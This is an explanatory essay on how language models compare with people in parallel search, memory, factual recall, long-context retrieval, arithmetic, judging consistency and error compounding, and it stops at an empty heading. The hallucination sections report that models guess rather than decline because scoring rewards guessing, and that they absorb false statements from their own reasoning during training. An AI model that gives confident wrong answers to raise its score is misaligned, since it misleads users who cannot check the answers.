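Splitting a task between a person and an agent can work better than leaving it to either alone. When Manus failed to find the files it needed for a data analysis, a person fetched them and the agent then did the analysis correctly, in 68.7% less time than the person took alone. This is only one example, and the agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the quality figures are out of date. The speed and cost advantages are less likely to have disappeared, though they will be smaller for newer models that reason for longer.

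### A search by 950 agents

Copies of a model help most when they can work on separate items without waiting for each other, as in translating a large program file by file or searching a huge collection for oddities.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search in which the company's biologists asked Claude to look through public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy genetic information from RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They picked out about 3,500 candidates and then the 20 most promising. One agent found a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial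 defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The enzyme was already known, and the claimed discovery was the arrangement around it. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

The task suited copies because each agent can examine one enzyme without knowing what the other agents have found. In the technical paper on the search, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why biologists had not searched this way before. Ordinary software can sort billions of sequences, but only by features specified in advance. Experts can notice things that nobody specified, but there are too few of them to look at all the data.

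The agents processed about 210 million tokens in 21 hours. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about 11,000 hours, or more than five working years, to read that much text. The agents' advantage came from their number, since each averaged fewer than three tokens a second, far below a model's writing speed. Many of them probably ran for only part of the 21 hours or spent much of that time waiting for other software.

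Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this type of analysis, which would make the speed-up large. But nobody timed scientists on the same search, so there is no measured human baseline.

### Who found the system first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Irish Times, reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His team had not published its work on the system, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its molecular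 biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately. He told CNN, in a story carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he thought human direction and earlier scientific knowledge had probably played a larger part than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and did not publish their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists.

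Before Mestre objected, Yoon and colleagues had cited the agents' records, which show that Claude found the repeats by examining the DNA sequences directly. The records are evidence of how an agent noticed the pattern, but they don't establish how much the instructions narrowed the search beforehand.

The dispute affects the speed claim as well as the credit. Mestre doubted that agents could have found the system so quickly without guidance, because it is rare and its repeats are hard to tell from random DNA. If experts had pointed the agents towards the right region, the experts would account for some of the time saved. Either way, the 21 hours covered only the search. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, which were slower, and they are still trying to find out what the system is for.

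### When extra copies stop helping

The first limit on the speed-up from many copies is that some steps depend on others. The formula for total speed-up also applies to copies, where s is the number of copies and f is the share of the work that has to happen in order. If that share is only 5%, 950 copies finish the job less than 20 times as fast as one copy. The copies can read 950 documents at once, but they can't write the conclusion until they finish reading, and they can't write one paragraph 950 times as fast.

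Copies also repeat each other's work, because each starts from the same weights and has no access to what the others have learned unless someone passes it on. Dolezal (2026), in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, examined 107 sessions in which agents worked on one software project. In 59 sessions, across 40 different assignments, agents worked out afresh that tests were failing because a package was missing its compiled files. In all, 68 facts came up repeatedly. Dosu, which published the analysis, sells shared memory for agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Dosu's own shared notes also contained wrong file paths and a claim that the cited source didn't support. Shared notes save copies time, but they can also spread the same mistake to all of them.

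Copies of a model can make the same mistakes without communicating, because they have the same weights. Sampling makes their random errors differ, so taking the most common answer from several copies removes many of them. But if training left the model with a false belief about a drug dose, most of 950 copies may give the same wrong dose, and their agreement will look like evidence that it is right.

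The effect is easy to calculate when copies estimate a number and someone averages their answers. Suppose each copy's error has the variance σ² (the average squared error) and the errors of any two copies have the correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of N copies then has the variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

As the number of copies grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the variance approaches ρσ². Averaging can therefore reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1/ρ, which has the same form as the limit on speed-up, with ρ in place of f. If the correlation is 0.3, averaging any number of copies is no better than averaging about 3.3 independent estimates.

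The same redundancy limits the gain from drawing many attempts at one problem and keeping the best. Gwern suggests training models to make more varied attempts. Combining different models, as Cassi AI's forecasting system does, also helps, but models trained on much the same text will still share some errors.

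## Memory of the training data and of the text at hand

A language model stores what it learned from its training text in its weights. They are the nearest thing it has to a person's long-term memory, though they usually hold no record of where each fact came from. The context window is closer to working memory. It holds the material for the current task, and its contents are lost afterward unless other software saves them.

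A language model's memory of its training data and its memory of the text at hand are both far larger than their human counterparts. A person reading a long report remembers the gist and turns back for the details, while a context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words exactly as written. A person would take about 52 hours to read that much. But unlike a person's long-term memory, a model's weights don't change as it works.

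### Guessing the next token

The cleanest direct comparison of models with people uses the pretraining task, predicting the next token. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues built a website where players went through a random passage from a large collection of web pages one token at a time. Players guessed the most likely next token, saw the real one, and then guessed the one after it. The 60 players earned $30 an hour. Some were staff or advisers of the researchers' lab, and the rest came from a Facebook group.

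The players made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, scored 56% on the same collection. The smallest model tested, GPT-Neo-125M, has 125 million weights and beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

One objection is that the test uses tokens, the model's own format, while people read and write words. A rare surname may consist of three tokens, and a player who knows the name still has to guess where the first token ends. The website reduced this problem by rejecting any entry that wasn't a token. Shlegeris and colleagues also left out the 6.3% of cases where players couldn't have entered the right answer, for example because it was a line break.

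In a version revised in 2024, they also recomputed the scores using only whole-word tokens, which make up 62% of the data. The gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the change came from removing awkward tokens, because the filter also removes many rare names, and models may know better than people how often such names occur. They still conclude that people predict worse than even small models. They think some people might beat a medium-sized model with enough practice, but that even the best are very unlikely to beat a much larger one.

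Training rewards a language model for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, not for picking the single likeliest token. Researchers summarise this with perplexity, which is 2 to the power L, where L is the average of −log₂ p and p is the probability given to the actual token. Lower perplexity is better. A predictor that always gives the actual token a probability of 1/12 has a perplexity of 12, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely options.

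Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity indirectly. In a second game, 54 people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by a small model, and stated how likely each was. By this estimate, people did worse than the small GPT-2 model. This is weaker evidence than the first game provides, because players had only 11 probabilities to choose from, some found the scoring hard to understand, and people who predict well but are bad at stating probabilities would still score poorly.

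GPT-2 predicted text better than people did, although people wrote more coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Some of those depend on facts that few people know. The prediction test therefore shows how much a model has retained from its training text, including regularities that a reader would never notice, but not that it writes better than people.

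### Why better predictors fit human readers worse

People may predict words better while reading than their typed guesses on a website show. Psychologists can check this without asking for guesses, because people read predictable words faster. They record how long a reader's eyes rest on each word, or how long the reader waits before pressing a key to reveal the next one, and compare these times with the probabilities a model gave the same words.

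In the earlier studies, models that predicted text more accurately also matched reading times more closely. Since about 2022 the relation has reversed, and models that predict better match reading times less closely. The newer models predict the words of a text better than readers do. In a 2026 opinion article, *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen argue that the cause is the models' memory of both their training text and the text they are processing.

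A typical English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model will probably give a high probability to "Tupelo", while many readers never learned the fact or have forgotten it. In one analysis that Oh and Linzen cite, models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and the gap was wider for larger models. Another study found that models fit reading times best after training on only about two billion tokens.

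Models also keep a more exact record than people do of what came earlier in a text. When a passage repeats, a model gives the repeated words a probability close to one. Readers predict them less accurately, and speed up less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word. People also lose track of who did what in sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", and models' probabilities don't reflect how much readers slow down there. In most studies, limiting a model's access to earlier words has brought its predictions closer to human reading times.

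Oh and Linzen call the evidence observational and preliminary. Most of the reading data come from ordinary texts such as newspaper articles, and nobody varied the readers' knowledge or the demands on their memory in a controlled way. Larger models differ from smaller ones in more than memory, and those other differences could contribute to the mismatch.

The size of the training text also shows that the advantage comes from quantity. A 12-year-old is fluent after 100 million words, so people learn far more per word than models do. Because the advantage depends on quantity, a model's stored knowledge is least dependable on subjects that its training text hardly mentions.

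### Why models state false facts

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement from a model. Part of the explanation is statistical. Kalai and Vempala proved the main result in 2024, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes it. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of statements of fact in that data. A well-calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often things are true, should produce false statements at a rate at least close to the monofact rate.

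Suppose the training data contain 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The monofact rate is then 20%, which suggests that about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training data. To be calibrated, a model has to produce such statements at about that rate. But it cannot know the dates, and a guess is right about once in 365 times.

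This applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by seeing them, but not to facts that follow from a rule, such as sums, where a model can compute an answer it has never seen. The argument also assumes that the model makes a statement, though it could instead output "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models seldom do so because training and testing reward guessing. They compare models to students facing hard exam questions. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth zero. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, proposes taking points off for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess that is right with probability p earns on average

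p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). If an error loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when p is above 50%, and if it loses three, only when p is above 75%.

Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical, but some evidence supports it. In simulations, Miao and Kearns found that more novelty in the training data led to more false statements, as predicted. Tests of real models also find that errors cluster in rare subjects. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented concepts, which have no true description, because researchers can't easily assemble verified answers on thousands of obscure topics. Models behave much the same way with invented concepts as with real but rare ones.

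### Facts that a model has stored but fails to recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even when the fact is stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then had it finish the statement or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed. For example, a model might say where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

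GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. They failed most often on rare facts. In the table, Calderon and colleagues measure how well known a fact is by the number of visits to the Wikipedia page that contains it.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-visited fifth of pages | Most-visited fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
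| Facts stored in the weights | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models had failed to recall directly, even though none of the questions needed several steps of logic. The gain was larger for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, where going over related ideas can bring it back, but they don't claim that the model's process resembles the human one.

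The 95% figure is compatible with the theory that rare facts lead to unavoidable errors, because the two concern different facts. Even an obscure Wikipedia page is fairly prominent, and other websites often copy it, so a model is much more likely to recall its contents than a birthday that appeared once in a local newspaper.

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall of facts. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a model may give the right answer in only a few attempts, and rewarding those attempts makes the answer more probable without adding new knowledge. This works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

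### Current error rates

The best models now answer about two-thirds of hard factual questions correctly from memory, but they differ widely in how often they answer the rest wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. It adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged if the model declines. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 against 46 for Fable 5.1.

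The published scores allow a rough breakdown of each model's answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

When Fable didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. The published figure is 11% for Carbon and 4% for an earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Guessing is therefore not inevitable, though Carbon's caution probably leads it to decline some questions that it would have got right. Carbon would be safer for users who can't check the answers, but those who can may prefer Fable.

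Improvement has been slower in one practical case. Models writing programs sometimes call for software packages that don't exist, and a criminal can register an invented name and wait for someone to install it. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned, compared with 3.59% for the best model in a comparable 2024 study. The 2026 group included smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and its results don't show how often the strongest models make this mistake. A person, or an agent with access to the list of packages, can avoid it by looking the name up.

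### How a model finds something in a long text

A model doesn't have to recall a fact that is already in its context window, but it does have to find it. It does this by a process called attention. To predict the next token, the model compares the current position with each earlier token and gives each comparison a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. The conversion is called softmax. If the token that holds the answer has the score s* and the other tokens have the scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the answer's share of the attention is

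a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Because the formula uses exponentials, a few high scores can outweigh thousands of low ones. Suppose the answer scores 12 and 32,000 irrelevant tokens score 0 each. The answer gets 84% of the attention. If one other token also scores 12, the answer's share drops to 46%, and with five others it drops to 16%. Length eventually matters too. With 320,000 irrelevant tokens and no other high-scoring token, the answer's share would be 34%.

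Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code at the end. The surrounding text was either neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, or more sentences of the same form about the codes of rivers and other things.

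Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model that Liu tested most fully, scored between 0.96 and 1.00 with up to 32,000 tokens of filler. With competing sentences in the same places, its accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Across all five models, the share of attention on the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in performance, and length explained 2% to 8%. Liu measured attention without changing it, so this correlation doesn't prove that lost attention caused the errors.

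Much of the fall in accuracy happened because the question had no single answer. Almost all the loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river, and nothing in the task as Liu describes it shows which code is right. At 32,000 tokens, a text contained about 50 rival codes on average, so a careful person who found them all could only guess and would be right about 2% of the time.

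The models lost more than this ambiguity explains. In a text of about 2,000 tokens, one rival cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability for the intended code to about a quarter, whereas an even split would have left half. Sentences about the codes of other things made very little difference, at least in texts of up to 2,000 tokens, so similar wording alone did little harm.

### Whether length itself does harm

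A year earlier, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge and put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant material between the facts and the question. At that length, Llama-3.1-8B still recited the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

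They then tried to remove distraction altogether, but filling the gap with blank space still hurt the results. So did masking, which hides the filler from the model's attention but keeps the numbering of positions, so the question still comes 30,000 positions after the facts. With masked filler of that length, the two open models' scores fell by between 7.9 and 50 percentage points, depending on the task.

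Liu replies that masking isn't a fair test of length, because it presents the model with a long empty gap that never occurs in training. When Liu masked the neutral filler in the code-finding task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did not lower its score when left visible.

This answers the masking experiment better than it answers the others. In one of the others, Du and colleagues inserted ordinary essays into school mathematics problems, and the accuracy of the model Mistral-7B fell from 70.6% to 35.5% at 26,250 tokens. An essay about start-up companies contains no rival values for the quantities in the problem. Liu also accepts that some padding hurts reasoning. Adding 4,096 tokens of blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%. Liu didn't test visible neutral text on exam questions beyond 4,096 tokens.

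The difference between finding one sentence and reasoning from several probably explains much of the disagreement. A longer text seems to make small models only slightly worse at finding one sentence that nothing contradicts, but it can make them much worse at reasoning.

A remedy from Du and colleagues fits both sets of results. They had the model first copy out the relevant facts, then answer from a new prompt containing only those facts and the question. Mistral-7B's accuracy at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. People do much the same thing when they take notes on a long file before writing a report. The method works only if the model can pick out the relevant facts, which is harder when they are scattered.

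### Tasks that need the whole text

Larger models generally did better in these experiments. In one task from Du and colleagues, the model has to add up three of 50 variables whose values appear in the text. With 30,000 tokens of masked filler, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 47%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, whose filler was blank space, made no mistakes at any length. Anthropic's Claude was an exception, losing 67.6 points on the exam questions when 30,000 blank tokens separated the facts from the question.

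A model's ability to find one passage is weak evidence of how well it combines many. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o on two sets of questions about collections of documents. On the easier set, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.4% at 4,000 tokens to 88.2% at 128,000. On the harder set, where the answer often depends on more than one document, it fell from 71.2% to 63.2%. Leelawat and Griffin found the same pattern in detective cases with much shorter texts.

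GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind the models of late 2026, so its losses are a poor guide to current performance. Newer tests contain harder problems of the same kind. In AA-LCR, one of the tests Artificial Analysis runs, models must draw conclusions from documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Another uses long, fragmented medical records of the kind professionals review for insurance claims, where a diagnosis in one file may change the meaning of a test result in another. A person would find this slow and tiring because they would have to keep rereading earlier pages, but they could take notes and work for as long as they needed.

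### Learning on the job

A new employee learns within a few months which customers pay late, which colleague has to approve a contract, and which written procedures nobody follows, and makes fewer mistakes as a result. A language model can use such information while it is in the context window, so it may process the tenth invoice of a session better than the first. But the session does not change the model's weights, and the next session starts without that experience.

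Developers could keep training a model on its own work, but the model may learn its mistakes along with its successes. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examined models' reasoning in attempts that ended in a correct answer and found that, in some models, up to 55% of the sentences were false. Training that rewards the whole attempt for its correct answer also reinforces those false sentences. In one check on 39 questions, a model chose the true fact 27 times before this training and 15 times after one round of it. The number of times it chose a false claim it had made up rose from 8 to 14.

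Most systems instead keep the weights fixed and store what they learn outside the model. In the simplest method, an agent writes notes to a file, and the software that runs it loads the file into the context window at the start of the next session. For larger collections, the software uses retrieval, which searches the stored documents for passages related to the current question and loads only those. The coding agents in Dolezal's analysis, which kept rediscovering the same missing files, needed a store of this kind.

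Looking facts up helps most where a model's own memory is weakest. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the scores of three models from late 2025:

| Model | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

When the models answered from memory, their scores were 46 points apart, compared with only 11 points when they used search. The two columns come from different questions, so each model's gain from search is only approximate. Even with search, the best model got about one answer in six wrong.

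Notes and retrieval replace only part of what a person gains from experience, because much of what an experienced nurse or negotiator knows has never been put into words. The model also has to look for the right note, which is difficult if nothing in the task suggests that one exists. Calderon and colleagues argue that knowledge in the weights still matters for speed, for fluency and for connecting facts from different places, because a model can't search for a connection it has no reason to suspect.

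A growing store of notes also brings back the problem of conflicting statements. If a note from March gives a supplier's old bank details and one from June gives the new ones, both may end up in the context window. Liu recommends resolving such conflicts before the text reaches the model, and thinks this should matter more than shortening the text. Deleting the March note is easy once someone notices it, but an agent that wrote both notes does not remember changing its records and has to work out from the dates which one to trust.

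## Precision and consistency over many steps

Ordinary computer programs are exact. A payroll program that multiplies hours by an hourly rate gets the correct product every month. Programs are also consistent, meaning they apply one rule to every case. A program that grants a tax credit to anyone earning less than a set amount treats the last applicant of the day like the first. Consistency doesn't make a rule right, and a program with the wrong threshold applies it to every applicant. But psychologists have found that consistency is very valuable even when the rule is crude.

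### Formulas against expert judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether experts or formulas are better at predicting what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole or an applicant will do well at law school. He concluded that formulas do at least as well as experts when both have the same information, a machine can read that information, and there are only a few possible outcomes (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*).

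In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners on 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job, with one point for each favourable fact. He compared the scores with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board. When the score predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", but the score gave a prediction for every man.

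Later research supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results of earlier studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht also cites a 2006 review of 48 predictions. Statistical formulas did better on 52% of them, experts did better on 10%, and the two were about even on 38%.

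The gap can be large in hiring and university admission. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies in which an expert and a formula combined much the same evidence about each candidate. The table gives the correlation between the prediction and what happened later, where 0 means the prediction was worthless and 1 means it was perfect.

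| What they predicted | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many of them had more information than the formula used. Some of the formula's lead may come from fitting its weights to the same people whose outcomes it then predicted. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts didn't do better than the formula on any.

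Part of the explanation is that experts are inconsistent. Researchers can use an expert's past ratings to estimate how much weight the expert usually gives each piece of evidence, and turn those weights into a formula. The formula predicts better than the expert it came from. For example, a manager who usually counts test scores twice as heavily as the interview might occasionally give a good interview too much weight. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that such departures from the usual weights make predictions less accurate overall.

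Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used records of 847 people from three assessments of managers to test formulas with random weights. Formulas that applied the same random weights to every candidate reliably beat the experts. In two of the three datasets, the experts did about as well as a scheme that drew new random weights for each candidate. Random weights can work because better results on most measures, such as tests and interviews, suggest a better manager. Kuncel and colleagues make the related point that changing the weights does little harm unless one of them switches from positive to negative.

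Recht adds that Meehl's scoring favours formulas almost by definition, because it averages over cases, and no method working from the same data can beat the best single prediction for each group on average. If 70% of a group of prisoners with identical data will keep to their parole, predicting success for all of them is right 70% of the time. An expert with no further information who predicts success for 70% of them and failure for the rest is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

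An expert can beat a formula by noticing something that the data leave out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday because he goes on 90% of Fridays, but the expert knows that he has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that experts can spot such exceptions, but insisted on counting how often they are right to overrule the formula. Kuncel and colleagues found that expert judgement has usually added little or nothing beyond the formula, and that people are good at collecting evidence but worse at combining it.

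### Long multiplication without tools

Language models are neither exact nor consistent by default. Multiplication is a good test of exactness, because every answer is either right or wrong.

On paper, the earlier example of 4,738 × 9,216 takes 16 one-digit products. The thousands digit of the answer depends on 8 × 9 + 3 × 2 + 7 × 1 + 4 × 6, which is 109. Adding the 6 carried from the column to the right makes 115, so the digit is 5 and 11 is carried. The number of one-digit products grows with the square of the length, so two nine-digit numbers need 81. A person starts on the right and writes down each carry. A model that has to give the answer immediately writes the leftmost digits first, although they depend on carries from columns it hasn't written.

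Training doesn't easily produce a procedure for multiplying long numbers. According to *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), models such as GPT-4 and the 90-billion-weight Llama 3.2 failed at four-digit multiplication, and other researchers had found that extra training on the task did not fix this. The difficulty was learning to connect digits that are far apart in the text. A small model did learn the task perfectly when its training began with worked solutions and gradually removed the written steps.

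Formatting also affects accuracy. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model of 4.8 million weights, trained on four-digit multiplication, got 89% of the products right when there was a space between the digits and 1% when there wasn't. Almost all of its remaining errors were off by exactly one, which is what a wrong carry produces.

Larger models make more errors on problems that take more work. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave several families of models 10,000 multiplication problems as text, images and, where possible, audio. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 16 and a product of two five-digit numbers without zeros scores 100. Accuracy fell sharply as the score rose and was often close to zero above 100. The models read the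 numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so the errors came from the calculation.

Writing out the steps helps, but each step must also be correct. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a very small model working on 983 × 43. It broke the problem into six easier products, from 900 × 40 down to 3 × 3, and got all six right. It then had to add the six results in one step, where a person would have kept a running total, and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

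By mid-2026, whether language models could do long multiplication depended on whether they could write out their reasoning first. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested them without written reasoning. Most models got more than 90% of three-digit products right, but even the leading ones failed at five-digit products.

*LLM Mental Math*, an informal test on a personal website, gave 67 models seven multiplications, five times each. In its June 2026 results, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. Models that reason before answering can work through a multiplication step by step, which would explain most of the difference between the two tests. The informal test is also easier than it looks, because nearly all its numbers are runs of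 consecutive digits, and their products may appear in the training text.

### How much a model's judgements vary

Developers often use a language model as a judge, to mark an answer against a list of criteria or to choose the better of two. Researchers have tested whether these judges are consistent, meaning that they give the same verdict when someone repeats the question, reorders the answers or rewords the instructions.

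A model can give a different verdict when asked the same question again. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model called Luna judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71 of them (86.6%). Jev, a specialised decision model that outputs a probability, was steadier, though on different items. It judged a set of chemistry answers five times and changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of them. Its average probability for each of those answers was between 40% and 60%.

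Language models' judgments also depend on the order of the options. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had language models compare pairs of research ideas in both orders. When judging which idea was more significant or clearer, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 72% to 76% of pairs. Verdicts on novelty and feasibility were more consistent.

Two people judging the same pairs of research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time, compared with about 64% for a person and a model and 82% for two models. In most disagreements, one judge called a tie, and opposite verdicts were rare. These figures compare different judges, so they don't show how often one person would change their own verdict.

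Rewording the instructions given to a language model judge can change its individual verdicts while barely affecting its average agreement with human judges. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the usual wording with four paraphrases. Verdicts changed, but no version agreed best with human judges across the datasets. When the researchers repeatedly redrew their sample of items, the usual wording came first in 5% to 24% of the draws, compared with about 20% expected if all five versions were equally good. A student's essay might therefore pass under one wording and fail under another.

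There is also some evidence that language models are consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) asked five leading models for yes-or-no verdicts on moral scenarios, each worded two ways. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs, but with so few pairs, the true rate for any model could be 20 percentage points lower.

Much of the difference between these results probably comes from how close the cases were. Jev's verdicts flipped only near 50%, and *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that small models judging computer code were most consistent on easy tasks. Qwen3-4B repeated its verdict just over 90% of the time on code repairs but between 70% and 80% of the time on software tests, where Qwen-2.5-coder's consistency was close to chance. Adding emotional language raised Qwen-2.5-coder's consistency to more than 80%, which shows that a judge can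 become more consistent because something irrelevant pushes all its verdicts the same way.

Models give more consistent verdicts when asked more than once. *Rehearse* (2026) had models judge each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if the two agreed. This cut the variation between runs from 5.1 points to 1.7, but left the pairs where order mattered without a verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared small numbers of votes with the majority of 50 runs. On average, it took 11 votes to match that majority with 95% probability. The majority is the model's usual answer, which may still be wrong.

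### How small errors compound

An answer that is right 99% of the time is good enough for many purposes, but not when hundreds of such answers depend on each other. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps fail independently of one another, then two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and s steps all succeed with probability

p^s

| Chance of getting one step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
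|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below half after 69 steps. Dividing the error rate by ten allows about ten times as many steps with the same chance of a perfect run.

The formula assumes that nobody notices and fixes errors. People doing long calculations often do, and so do models that check their work, so the formula describes unchecked execution better than careful problem solving. Still, *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a benchmark of university science problems, shows errors building up in strong models. They often carried out individual steps correctly but failed to keep intermediate results correct through a long derivation.

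Some failures on long problems have causes other than compounding error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on chains of simple sums, each using the result of the one before. Most failed by seven steps and all by 12. But GPT-4o mini solved every problem of up to four steps and none of five or more. If its chance of getting a step right had been constant, a perfect score on 50 four-step problems would have meant a high score at five steps too. Such a sudden drop suggests a systematic fault in either the model or the test. The models tested were small or from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models get much further.

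### MAKER

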